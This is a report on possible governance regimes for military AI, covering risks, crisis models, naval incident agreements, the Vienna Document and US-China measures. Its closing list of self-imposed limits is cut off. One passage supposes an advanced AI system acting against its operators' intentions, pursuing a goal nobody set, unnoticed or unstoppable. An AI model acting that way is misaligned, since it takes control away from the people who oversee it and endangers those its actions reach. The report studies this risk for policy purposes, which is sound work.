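# Future governance regimes for military AI: confidence-building measures, risk-reduction measures, arrangements and treaties

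## What would a military AI regime have to govern?

Military AI is machine-learning and other AI software that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence, command, logistics or cyber operations. A regime for it would be the rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern that use, whether or not the rules are legally binding. States have so far built only parts of one. Most of the diplomacy has concerned one kind of system, autonomous weapons, and has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

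### Five kinds of system

Armed forces use AI for many tasks that don't involve weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists supply convoys, spare parts, recruitment and telemedicine alongside targeting. Most of the danger that diplomats and analysts discuss comes from five kinds of system.

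An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is therefore not necessarily autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The nearest fielded example is in the war in Ukraine, where many drones carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, as Mother Jones (2026) reported. Such a drone meets the definition only if its software selects the target rather than following one the pilot chose.

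Decision-support systems propose targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who decides. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon is using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in the US-Israeli war against Iran. Older and more specialised examples include Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) lists among the AI products already deployed.

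Surveillance systems search sensor data, satellite images and intercepted communications for patterns that human analysts would miss or find too late. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Surveillance is hard to separate from decision support, since a list of detections can easily be used as a list of targets.

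Cyber agents are programs that defend or attack computer networks with little supervision. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe both uses only in general terms, including network monitoring, incident response and stronger offensive tools. Armed forces keep such tools secret, and it is hard to name a confirmed example in military service.

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The usual example of automation in these systems is Perimetr, the Soviet-era system for automated nuclear retaliation that Western writers call the Dead Hand. Perimetr is good evidence that a state will automate part of its nuclear forces. An essay in War on the Rocks attributes the claim that it now uses AI to "some media reports", which is too weak a source to show that any state has put AI in its nuclear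 forces. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making.

### Four forms of regime

States could govern military AI systems through confidence-building measures, risk-reduction measures, arrangements or treaties. These differ in how firmly they bind a state and how thoroughly anyone checks its compliance.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rivals take to share information, keep lines of communication open or follow rules for encounters, without limiting their arsenals. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States, a practice dating from the Cold War, after invading Ukraine. A risk-reduction measure is a limit a state places on its own use or deployment of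 a system, alone or in parallel with others, to make accident or escalation less likely. An arrangement is a standing voluntary commitment among a group of states, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law.

| Form | What a state undertakes | How binding | How far others check |
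|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | To inform rivals, keep talking, or behave predictably in encounters | No legal duty as a rule; a state can stop at will | Partners notice silence, but can rarely test whether a message is complete |
| Risk-reduction measure | To limit its own use or deployment | National policy, which a government can reverse | Usually only the state's own commanders and officials |
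| Arrangement | To follow shared principles or lists within a group | Political commitment, with some cost to reputation | Meetings and reports among members |
| Treaty | To keep the rules in the text | Legal duty | Anything from no checks to on-site inspection |

More legally binding agreements do not always have stronger verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, is legally binding but has no inspection system.

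Writers use "confidence-building" and "risk reduction" loosely. Shoker and colleagues count as confidence-building both additive measures, in which states adopt new protocols, and restrictive ones, in which they limit behaviour or capabilities. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication of American and Chinese experts, Melanie Sisson groups confidence-building measures with mutual statements and binding agreements as mechanisms of governance. Colin Kahl's reply in the same publication lists notices of exercises alongside pledges of human control. This report distinguishes the two terms by whether a measure restricts the use of weapons, so an exchange of information alone is a confidence-building measure and a limit on use is a risk-reduction measure, even when two rivals adopt the limit at the same time.

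### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of war, already applies to attacks with any of these systems in an armed conflict. It requires the warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. (The United States is not a party to the Protocol.) For AI, this means reviewing algorithms and data as well as hardware, a kind of review for which Persi Paoli and colleagues find few precedents, and probably repeating the review whenever the system learns and changes. The CCW's expert group has also agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on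 the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Its members still dispute whether the law requires human control as such. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider human control an implicit requirement, while the United States treats control and judgement as useful guidance on how to comply. All these rules concern weapons and attacks, so they don't cover matters such as how a navy should signal to a rival that its drone has malfunctioned.

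### Six risks

A regime might address the risks of accident, unintended escalation, nuclear use, harm to civilians, the spread of military AI to more states and armed groups, and loss of control over advanced AI systems. These risks overlap, and one can lead to another.

An accident begins when software produces a wrong result in conditions its designers did not foresee. It then acts, or prompts a hurried operator to act, before anyone finds the error. The best-documented case involves the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar by programmed criteria rather than by machine learning. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew.

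According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight profile as it began its descent matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles available all over the world. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about one minute to decide. Trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, they fired within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the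 software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war, of which nine were successful shots at Iraqi missiles and two (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft.

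The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, traced part of the trouble to a mismatch between the batteries' design and the war they were used in. Engineers had designed the largely automatic operating protocol for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to occur. Hawley notes that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the finding never reached the operators' training. He describes the result as automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine, and blames the crews less than the decisions developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

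This matters for any rule on human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, approve, refuse or stop a system's action. In the Tornado case people decided to launch, so the launch would have complied with a regime that required only human approval. Misidentification of this kind still happens. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*.

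Military AI could cause unintended escalation even when it works as designed. If two adversaries field systems that react to each other faster than commanders can follow, one system could read a movement as hostile and respond, the other could respond in turn, and the exchange could grow before anyone can stop it. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the common name for this scenario, "flash war". Escalation can also happen more slowly, through human decisions. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that commanders may rely more on AI recommendations as AI shortens the time for judgement. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that even a reliable warning can push a government into visible action before it understands what the warning means. Shoker and colleagues, however, noted that by early 2024 the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine had not appeared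 to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so their case is a poor guide to a standoff between forces still at peace.

A false alarm could lead to nuclear use if an AI system in the warning chain reported an attack that was not happening, officers trusted it, and a leader with minutes to decide ordered a launch. Conventional operations could also lead to nuclear use. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to Sisson's publication, observes that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so an adversary may not be able to tell which kind of operation it is seeing. The temptation to automate varies between states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has less reason to take dangerous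 risks with AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in the launch decision, but says this consensus lacks agreed definitions and any mechanism of accountability.

A system that works quickly but makes errors can harm civilians. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how software can label a civilian as a fighter or underestimate the damage around a target. An officer under pressure may then accept the output, and the strike goes ahead. Biased data is one cause of such errors. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that if the training images suggest that most combatants are men, a surveillance drone may mark a civilian man as a combatant. Figures on the scale of this harm are scarce. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes to drone strikes more than 80 per cent of the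 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but only some of those drones were semi-autonomous, so the figure is weak evidence of harm from AI.

Military AI spreads when armed groups adapt commercial or open-source software, or when military systems leak onto the illegal market. More actors can then strike with less training, and a smaller share of them take part in any agreement. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Shoker and colleagues argue that export controls on computer hardware can slow the spread of language models but cannot stop it.

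Loss of control means that an advanced AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they either do not notice or cannot stop it. For example, a military force might connect a highly capable model to its networks, give it authority to act because people are too slow, and then find it pursuing a goal nobody set. Kahl treats this danger as a parallel subject for Washington and Beijing, separate from his proposals for encounters between their armed forces. Separating the two makes practical sense because private laboratories build the most advanced models, and an agreement between defence ministries might not cover them.

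### How a crisis unfolds

Sisson, Kahl and Sun contributed to a publication that grew out of unofficial US-Chinese talks, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Sisson models what she calls an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through four phases.

Initiation is the original cause, either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI-enabled system in a provocative or dangerous way, whether or not the government realizes this. Action is what the system then does, which is all that other states can observe. Effect is the damage to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment. Response is what the harmed state does next. It may contain the damage at home, fight the force it holds responsible, or retaliate. An armed response may also rely on AI-enabled systems, which can fail or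 provoke a further response, escalating the crisis.

She lists three kinds of technical failure: an error in the model that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot identify (she puts the "black-box problem" and malicious AI here), and a distortion of signals by natural causes, including events in space. She also lists four kinds of government use. A state may disrupt the function of something, for example by corrupting or flooding its data, or destroy that function by cyber or physical means, and either act may be intentional, or else accidental or unauthorised. The victim sees the same action whichever of the seven sources caused it, so the response depends heavily on attribution, which means establishing who caused an event and whether by intent, error or malfunction.

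The Tornado case fits the model fairly well. The over-broad criteria were the initiating error, the launch was the action, and two deaths were the effect. The response was an inquiry in which the two allies openly shared evidence. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival, the same three phases could have had much worse consequences. However, the British board named eight contributory factors, including crew training, aircraft routing and the conduct of a battery cut off from its headquarters, which do not fit obviously into a list of single initiators. Sisson accepts that her model simplifies, and she does not claim that it predicts anything. She means it to give officials from both countries a structure for discussion.

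Sun wants a person to approve each action in nuclear command and lethal targeting, or at least to supervise and be able to intervene. He thinks some surveillance and logistics could run without constant human control. He adds that human control has to be demonstrable, because in many systems the supervisor's role amounts to formal approval, a description that also fits the Patriot crews.

Sisson uses the four phases to distinguish two kinds of regime. Governance regimes lower the chance of a crisis by requiring some behaviour and prohibiting other behaviour, for example by banning a type of weapon. Preparedness regimes limit the consequences of a crisis, for example through a plan to protect civilians after an attack. A crisis hotline can do both, because it may clear up a false alarm before anyone fires and may stop the retaliation after someone has. Kahl's objection that outsiders can hardly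 tell a drone or satellite with AI from one without it also applies to the rules of a governance regime.

### Why nobody can yet rank the risks

States with limited time and trust would want to govern the worst dangers first. Sisson sets out three ways to rank these dangers, but finds no basis for more confidence in one way than in the others.

A common way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. This fails for AI-powered crises because no widely accepted method can estimate the probability of any category of them. As an invented example, suppose that a recurring targeting error kills 100 people about once in ten years, an expected toll of 10 a year. Suppose also that a false nuclear warning would kill a million people, and that its yearly probability is somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Its expected toll is then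 between 1 and 1,000 a year, so it could rank far below the targeting error or far above it.

Even for the Patriot, which several boards investigated, the probability of engaging a friendly aircraft depends on what is counted. Two of 11 engagements involved friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board instead counted the occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft, which it put in the millions, giving a rate of roughly one in a million or less. Both rates are correct, but they would support very different rules.

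Another method is to list the foreseeable ways each category of system, such as surveillance, command or cyber, could start a crisis, and give more weight to categories with more entries. Nobody can foresee every scenario, so the weights are based on an incomplete list. They also depend on how finely analysts divide the scenarios, since one scenario split into five counts five times.

The remaining method is to assess maturity, or how soon an AI capability will be ready for use in a military platform. It is the easiest of the three to apply, but it relies on forecasts of product development that need constant revision, and it does not measure how dangerous a capability is. States could, however, combine any of the three methods with a judgement of severity.

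Sun shares these doubts and proposes a hybrid approach that gives priority to mature applications close to deployment and monitors emerging ones. He considers maturity the most practical guide, but fears that using it alone would miss a technology that suddenly comes into use. This is a sensible order of work, and two governments could begin on it without agreeing on how likely any of the risks are. But it doesn't settle how much effort should go into monitoring, and a government worried about drone swarms would disagree about that with one worried about runaway AI.

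His more modest suggestion, that armed forces keep records, may be more useful. They would log errors by nature and impact, and regularly report cases in which a system's decisions departed far from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Enough of these entries, along with a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong, would begin to supply the missing probabilities for common failures. The records would help much less with rare and enormous failures, because no government wants to let enough of them happen to estimate their probability.

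## What could confidence-building measures do between rival forces?

Error records would help engineers and planners over years, but an officer who meets a rival's drone has only minutes to judge whether it is attacking, provoking, doing routine work or malfunctioning. Confidence-building measures can make that judgement easier by keeping ordinary conduct regular enough that unusual conduct stands out.

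Suppose, as an invented example, that captains see rival craft come within 500 metres 101 times, and that one of these approaches is an attack. Both navies then forbid coming that close. Attackers still do so, but the only harmless craft that does has a steering fault. If captains now see one attacker and the one faulty craft, the rule has removed nearly all the false alarms. However, the faulty craft is in more danger than before, because half of all close approaches are now attacks and a captain has good reason to shoot at it. Rules on conduct therefore work best alongside some way of reporting a fault.

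Military AI makes a rival's intent harder to read. Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even developers may not know how a system reached its output, and that a rival may misconstrue an erroneous one. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain that a human crew can act on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." Software follows its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else, and if the radio link fails, nobody can call it back. Language models have since become able to parse such an order, but a rival still cannot see how the software aboard a particular craft would interpret it.

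### What the American and Soviet navies agreed

The usual model for rules between rival forces is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their captains tried to make each other give way. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker, which was screening a carrier in the Sea of Japan, collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier USS Essex.

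Under the agreement, a ship shadowing the other side's ships must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not hamper a formation or a carrier launching aircraft. Captains must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and must not launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge. Pilots must not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them. Captains use internationally recognised signals to show what they are about to do, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice by radio before activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

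Naval officers from the two countries meet every year to review the incidents, and between meetings they exchange information on collisions through their naval attachés. Most complaints are therefore handled by people who know how ships handle, rather than by politicians who might have to answer them in public.

The agreement relies on captains to judge what distance is safe and sets no minimum in metres. This worked tolerably well between experienced sailors, but a programmer would have to turn that judgement into a number, and two navies could easily choose different ones.

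CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine officer Thomas Shugart, credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, though not with ending them. Counts of incidents before and after 1972 can't show how much the rules achieved, because relations between Washington and Moscow were improving over the same years. The failures are more informative. In the 1980s, Soviet warships "shouldered" American ships, pushing against them to drive them off. In the best-known case, in February 1988, the Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed. Each captain understood what the other was doing, so clearer signals would not have helped.

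The same limit showed in March 2023, when a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Shugart (2024) argues in the CNAS report *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew, but doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the incident. A rule that also covered uncrewed aircraft would have made the violation plain, but the pilot could still have committed it.

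### Notice and questions on land

The Vienna Document offers the fullest set of measures for land and air forces. The current version, from 2011, applies among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States. A state must give the others at least 42 days' notice of an exercise in Europe that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. It must also invite observers if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. A state that sees an unusual and unscheduled movement of forces can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting.

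Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered at its border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later. Other governments could draw conclusions from Russia's silence, but the procedure gave them no means of stopping the invasion.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) proposes that states borrow from the Vienna Document through voluntary measures, since he accepts that they are unlikely to amend it soon. His reasoning starts from the difference between software and hardware. Armed forces will not let a rival inspect their software, and engineers do not yet have reliable ways to test it anyway. But if a state stations a reconnaissance drone with AI navigation near a border, its neighbours may care more about why the drone is there than how well its software works.

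He draws on three chapters. Under the chapter on defence planning, states would add AI to the information they already exchange on budgets, research, major purchases and doctrine, and would discuss it at the OSCE's seminars for senior officers. Under the chapter on contacts, a state that fields a new type of major weapon has to demonstrate it to the others, and the demonstration could include the weapon's AI functions. An army might show how an armoured vehicle plans and adjusts its route without disclosing the algorithm or the training data. The chapter on risk reduction has a procedure for hazardous military incidents. If a drone's navigation failed and it strayed into a neighbour's airspace, the state that owned it would explain the incident through a standing point of contact. States would also record the place, the equipment and the type of failure in a shared repository.

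The incident procedure is the most useful part because it deals with a particular machine when its behaviour causes alarm. A demonstration is much weaker evidence, since the host chooses the vehicle, the route and the weather, but even a staged one lets foreign officers ask questions. Miotto can also point to a rough precedent for agreement on software. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities. He leaves out warships and nuclear command, which the Vienna Document does not cover, so his proposal would need a naval counterpart.

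### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre outline that counterpart, which they call an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft operate, mainly in the air and at sea. States would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult about incidents, possibly over a hotline. The agreement need not be legally binding, but CNAS thinks states would have to put it in writing so that each knew what to expect.

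Rules on conduct are attractive because a rival can see whether they are being kept. Anyone with a radar can tell whether a drone passed too close, even though nobody can see from outside how its software works. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be as self-enforcing as possible. The ban on refusing quarter has this quality, since an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death instead of surrendering.

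They discuss three possible provisions, and find a drawback in each:

- Under a "shoot second" posture, a state declares that its autonomous craft will not fire first but will return fire. If every state adopted it, none of these craft would start an exchange. But some declarations of this kind aren't credible, especially a claim that leaders could do nothing to stop the machine.
- Lights, paint or radio broadcasts would mark a craft's degree of autonomy. But many craft switch between modes, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own systems, so a foreign observer could do worse. A signal that others trust but misunderstand may be more dangerous than no signal.
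- Some areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route, would be off limits to autonomous systems. The most dangerous areas are usually the ones that states dispute, however, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim.

The first and third of these are risk-reduction measures because they limit what a state does with its own weapons, but they would probably appear in the same text as the signals.

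Rules can also fail when a new weapon can't follow them safely. Under the old law of naval prizes, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to do this exposed themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A navy operating an uncrewed submarine that depends on hiding would have the same reason to ignore a rule on lights and broadcasts. Surface vessels and large drones would lose less concealment by following the rule, because radar can usually find them anyway.

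### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested ideas of this kind at a 2023 workshop with American officials, officers, AI experts and academics. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is a participant's account, and a favourable one, since the charity's fund had given the project $100,000. The draft rules covered all uncrewed systems, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. If they covered only autonomous craft, a navy could evade them by claiming that its craft were remotely piloted. An adversary could not check this from a distance because the difference lies in the software. A remotely piloted craft may also switch to autonomous control when it loses its link.

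The participants had existing agreements to work from. The United States and China signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and added a supplement on air-to-air encounters in 2015. Both countries also follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, voluntary rules that Pacific navies adopted in 2014. Shugart found that these texts fit uncrewed craft badly, starting with their definitions. The 2014 memorandum bases its definition of a military vessel on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, so a vessel with nobody aboard seems to fall outside it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise finds no clear rules on how an uncrewed vessel could gain the legal status of a warship.

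The texts also leave practical gaps for uncrewed craft. Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should avoid shining lasers at people or lights at a ship's bridge, but no rule covers blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. The memorandum's rule against boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent does little to protect a craft that doesn't count as one. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took a US underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it days later. Uncrewed craft may also lack equipment for the radio frequencies listed in the texts. The 2015 supplement is ambiguous on how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision and gives little guidance for when two of them meet. All these texts rely on the international collision regulations, which assume a master and a lookout on board.

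Shugart proposes three ways to close the gaps. Washington could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. It could negotiate short amendments with Beijing. Or the two could draft fuller rules that include working radio frequencies, a signal that a craft is no longer under control, and zones where uncrewed craft go unarmed during a crisis. Either side could suspend most of these fuller rules at any time, which looks like a serious weakness, though a declared suspension would at least warn the other side to expect different behaviour.

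Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran the exercise. It was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and the United States sending forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft. Groups of participants played the crisis with different measures already in place.

Their main conclusion, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them or breaks them. Shugart gave the outlet three reasons: the United States would probably program its craft that way anyway, a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing, and one predictable side is safer than none. The exercise also suggested that the measures might do little in a full-blown crisis. A government may then want to use drones as an intermediate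 step between protest and killing, because losing one kills no one. Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

One exercise can't establish how Beijing would behave. Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese delegation, so non-Chinese participants presumably guessed at China's moves. The case for the United States acting alone depends less on those guesses than the other arguments do, because it rests mainly on what the country gains from being predictable.

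### What Washington and Beijing would have to reveal

Kahl's reply to Sisson lists eight measures for the two governments to explore. The measures differ greatly in how much each side would have to disclose.

| What each side reveals | Kahl's measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its forces | A shared classification of failures and incidents; shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions; a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control |
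| How it authenticates official messages | A ban on using AI to fake or alter communications between the two governments, with agreed checks on text and voice |
| How it tests | An exchange of testing principles and documented processes, but not code |
| Its plans, and later some of its mistakes | Notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces, followed by an account of the safety lessons |
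| That one of its systems has failed | Standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system causes unintended effects |
| Who authorises fire in routine encounters | A pledge that a person will approve any use of weapons |

The measures that reveal least are the easiest to start with, but they would do little directly to help an officer facing an unexplained drone. A common vocabulary is useful mainly because the two sides need it for the notices and failure reports, which could help explain what the officer sees. Governments will find the failure reports hardest to make, because a navy that admits a malfunction embarrasses itself and may show its rival which system to exploit. Kahl would have states give notice of exercises, and Sun would add deployments.

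The two governments also disagree about whether trust or practical measures should come first. American officials tend to think that practical measures build trust. Xiao Qian, another Chinese contributor to Sisson's publication, considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward, and suggests beginning with exchanges in less sensitive areas such as AI safety principles. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals. The two countries' armed forces held regular talks on maritime safety under a 1998 agreement until 2022. The talks have since resumed, and the South China Morning Post reports a three-day meeting in Qingdao.

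Some analysts see those talks as a model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two governments can sustain such a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the AI dialogue that followed the Trump-Xi summit to remain a modest exchange of technical practice. Their caution is reasonable for a first meeting, but it would leave the rules for encounters to the armed forces, whose talks Beijing has already broken off once.

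### Two ships meet

A hypothetical encounter shows what the measures could change. State A sends a 12-metre uncrewed vessel to observe a frigate of state B in waters that both claim. The frigate is almost stationary when its radar operator detects the vessel five kilometres away, approaching at 30 knots. At that speed, it will arrive in a little over five minutes.

At first no measures are in place. The frigate's captain knows that Ukraine and the Houthis have used uncrewed vessels against ships. She calls the vessel by radio, but it has no equipment to reply. Either an operator ashore or software may be steering it. She could jam its control link, but if an operator is steering, jamming may hand control to the software. She could fire a warning shot, but she doesn't know whether the software would classify that as an attack. Meanwhile A's headquarters may believe its vessel is still two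 kilometres further off. CGSR (2025), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that uncrewed vessels make it harder to anticipate how an encounter short of war will escalate. When the vessel is one kilometre away, the captain has about a minute left, roughly as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003.

Now suppose that A and B have agreed on signals and a minimum distance of one kilometre. A has also declared a "shoot second" posture, and four days ago it announced the area where its uncrewed vessels would exercise. The frigate is outside this area, so the captain knows from the start that the vessel has left it. The vessel's broadcast identifies it as an uncrewed vessel of A's navy, and the position it gives matches the radar. The captain reports to her headquarters, which calls A's headquarters with four minutes left.

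If the vessel is on a routine mission, it turns away before it reaches one kilometre, and nobody has to decide how to respond. If its steering has failed, it broadcasts a signal that it is out of control. Crewed ships already signal this with two red lights in a vertical line. The captain can then move out of its path, and A can confirm the fault. The measures are most useful in this case, because without them a faulty vessel on a steady course looks like an attacking one.

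If A is attacking, the measures may do harm, because its vessel can broadcast the same signals and a captain who believes them loses time. The "shoot second" promise would reassure her about a vessel armed with missiles, but not about one full of explosives, which attacks by colliding rather than firing. She also needs to know what A's software treats as being fired upon. If a warning shot is enough, the ordinary way of telling a ship to keep away would start the exchange that the promise was meant to prevent. A workable declaration would have to cover warning shots and jamming explicitly.

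The captain should therefore still set a distance at which she will act, whatever the signals indicate. But the confidence-building measures give her several more minutes, a number to call and a reason to expect most approaches to end harmlessly.

### Faked signals, exposed weaknesses and bolder captains

The obvious objection to any system of signals is that rivals can use it to deceive. A craft can broadcast a false identity, and no outsider can confirm the rules of engagement in its software. CNAS therefore recommends basing agreements on things the other side can observe, such as position, speed, lights and visible weapons, and checking broadcasts against other sensors. Repetition also discourages cheating, since a navy that fakes a distress signal once can't expect a rival to believe the next one. This deterrent works in peacetime, when the two navies will meet again, but it is much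 weaker before a surprise attack, when one successful deception might be worth more than years of credibility. Shugart believes that the side that strikes first in a modern naval battle has a large advantage, which makes such deception tempting.

Another objection is that openness helps an adversary. Kahl acknowledges that the transparency needed to build confidence may create vulnerabilities, or at least the fear of them. An opponent who knows that a drone will not fire first can crowd it, net it or tow it away. Forces may also provoke a drone to study its response. Horowitz and Scharre point out that even sharing good testing practice may make a rival's weapons more reliable.

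The best answer to the concern that disclosure helps a rival is to disclose mainly what the rival would learn anyway. A navy gives away little by publishing how far its autonomous ships stay from other vessels when passing, because opponents can measure those distances within weeks. It can keep the limits of its image recognition secret, since other captains don't need to know them to avoid a collision. This argument is convincing for rules of the road but less so for exchanges about testing, where each government has to decide whether it is more afraid of a rival's machines being competent or being unreliable.

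The hardest objection to these measures is that making encounters safer encourages more of them. If Beijing wants American ships to stay away from its coast, the risk of an accident works in its favour. Shugart himself thinks that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage American operations. From their point of view, rules that make close surveillance safe would protect the side doing the surveillance. Uncrewed craft make the problem worse, because commanders already take more chances when no crew is at risk. American and Chinese forces have also kept having dangerous encounters despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014.

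Defenders of the measures can answer that rules sometimes limit damage even when they fail to prevent a clash. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they mostly used fists and clubs. The fighting was still deadly, but firearms would probably have killed many more. Both sides now regularly violate the agreements. Such rules also carry a risk, because a government may treat a violation as grounds for a harsher response than it would otherwise have made.

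Whether rules make captains bolder depends a good deal on what the rules require. A rule that only forbids interference with drones would favour whichever side sends more of them. A minimum distance would also protect the ship that the drones are watching, so Beijing would have more reason to accept it. It would not settle who may sail in the disputed waters, and a government that wants a confrontation there could still start one.

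## Which limits could states adopt without a treaty, above all on nuclear weapons?

A navy that orders its drones to stay a kilometre away from foreign ships is limiting what its own forces do, so the order is a risk-reduction measure. Governments often have selfish reasons to adopt such limits even if no rival does, because a weapon that fires at the wrong moment also endangers its owner.

Self-imposed limits on military AI mostly work in one of five ways:

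- A person has to authorise certain actions, such as each attack. This is easy to write into an order, but its value depends on what the person knows and how much time there is.
- Armed forces keep AI out of a function altogether, such as sending a nuclear launch order. They then have to decide which software counts as AI.
- A system may operate only inside a set area. Software can enforce the boundary as long as it knows its position, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation.
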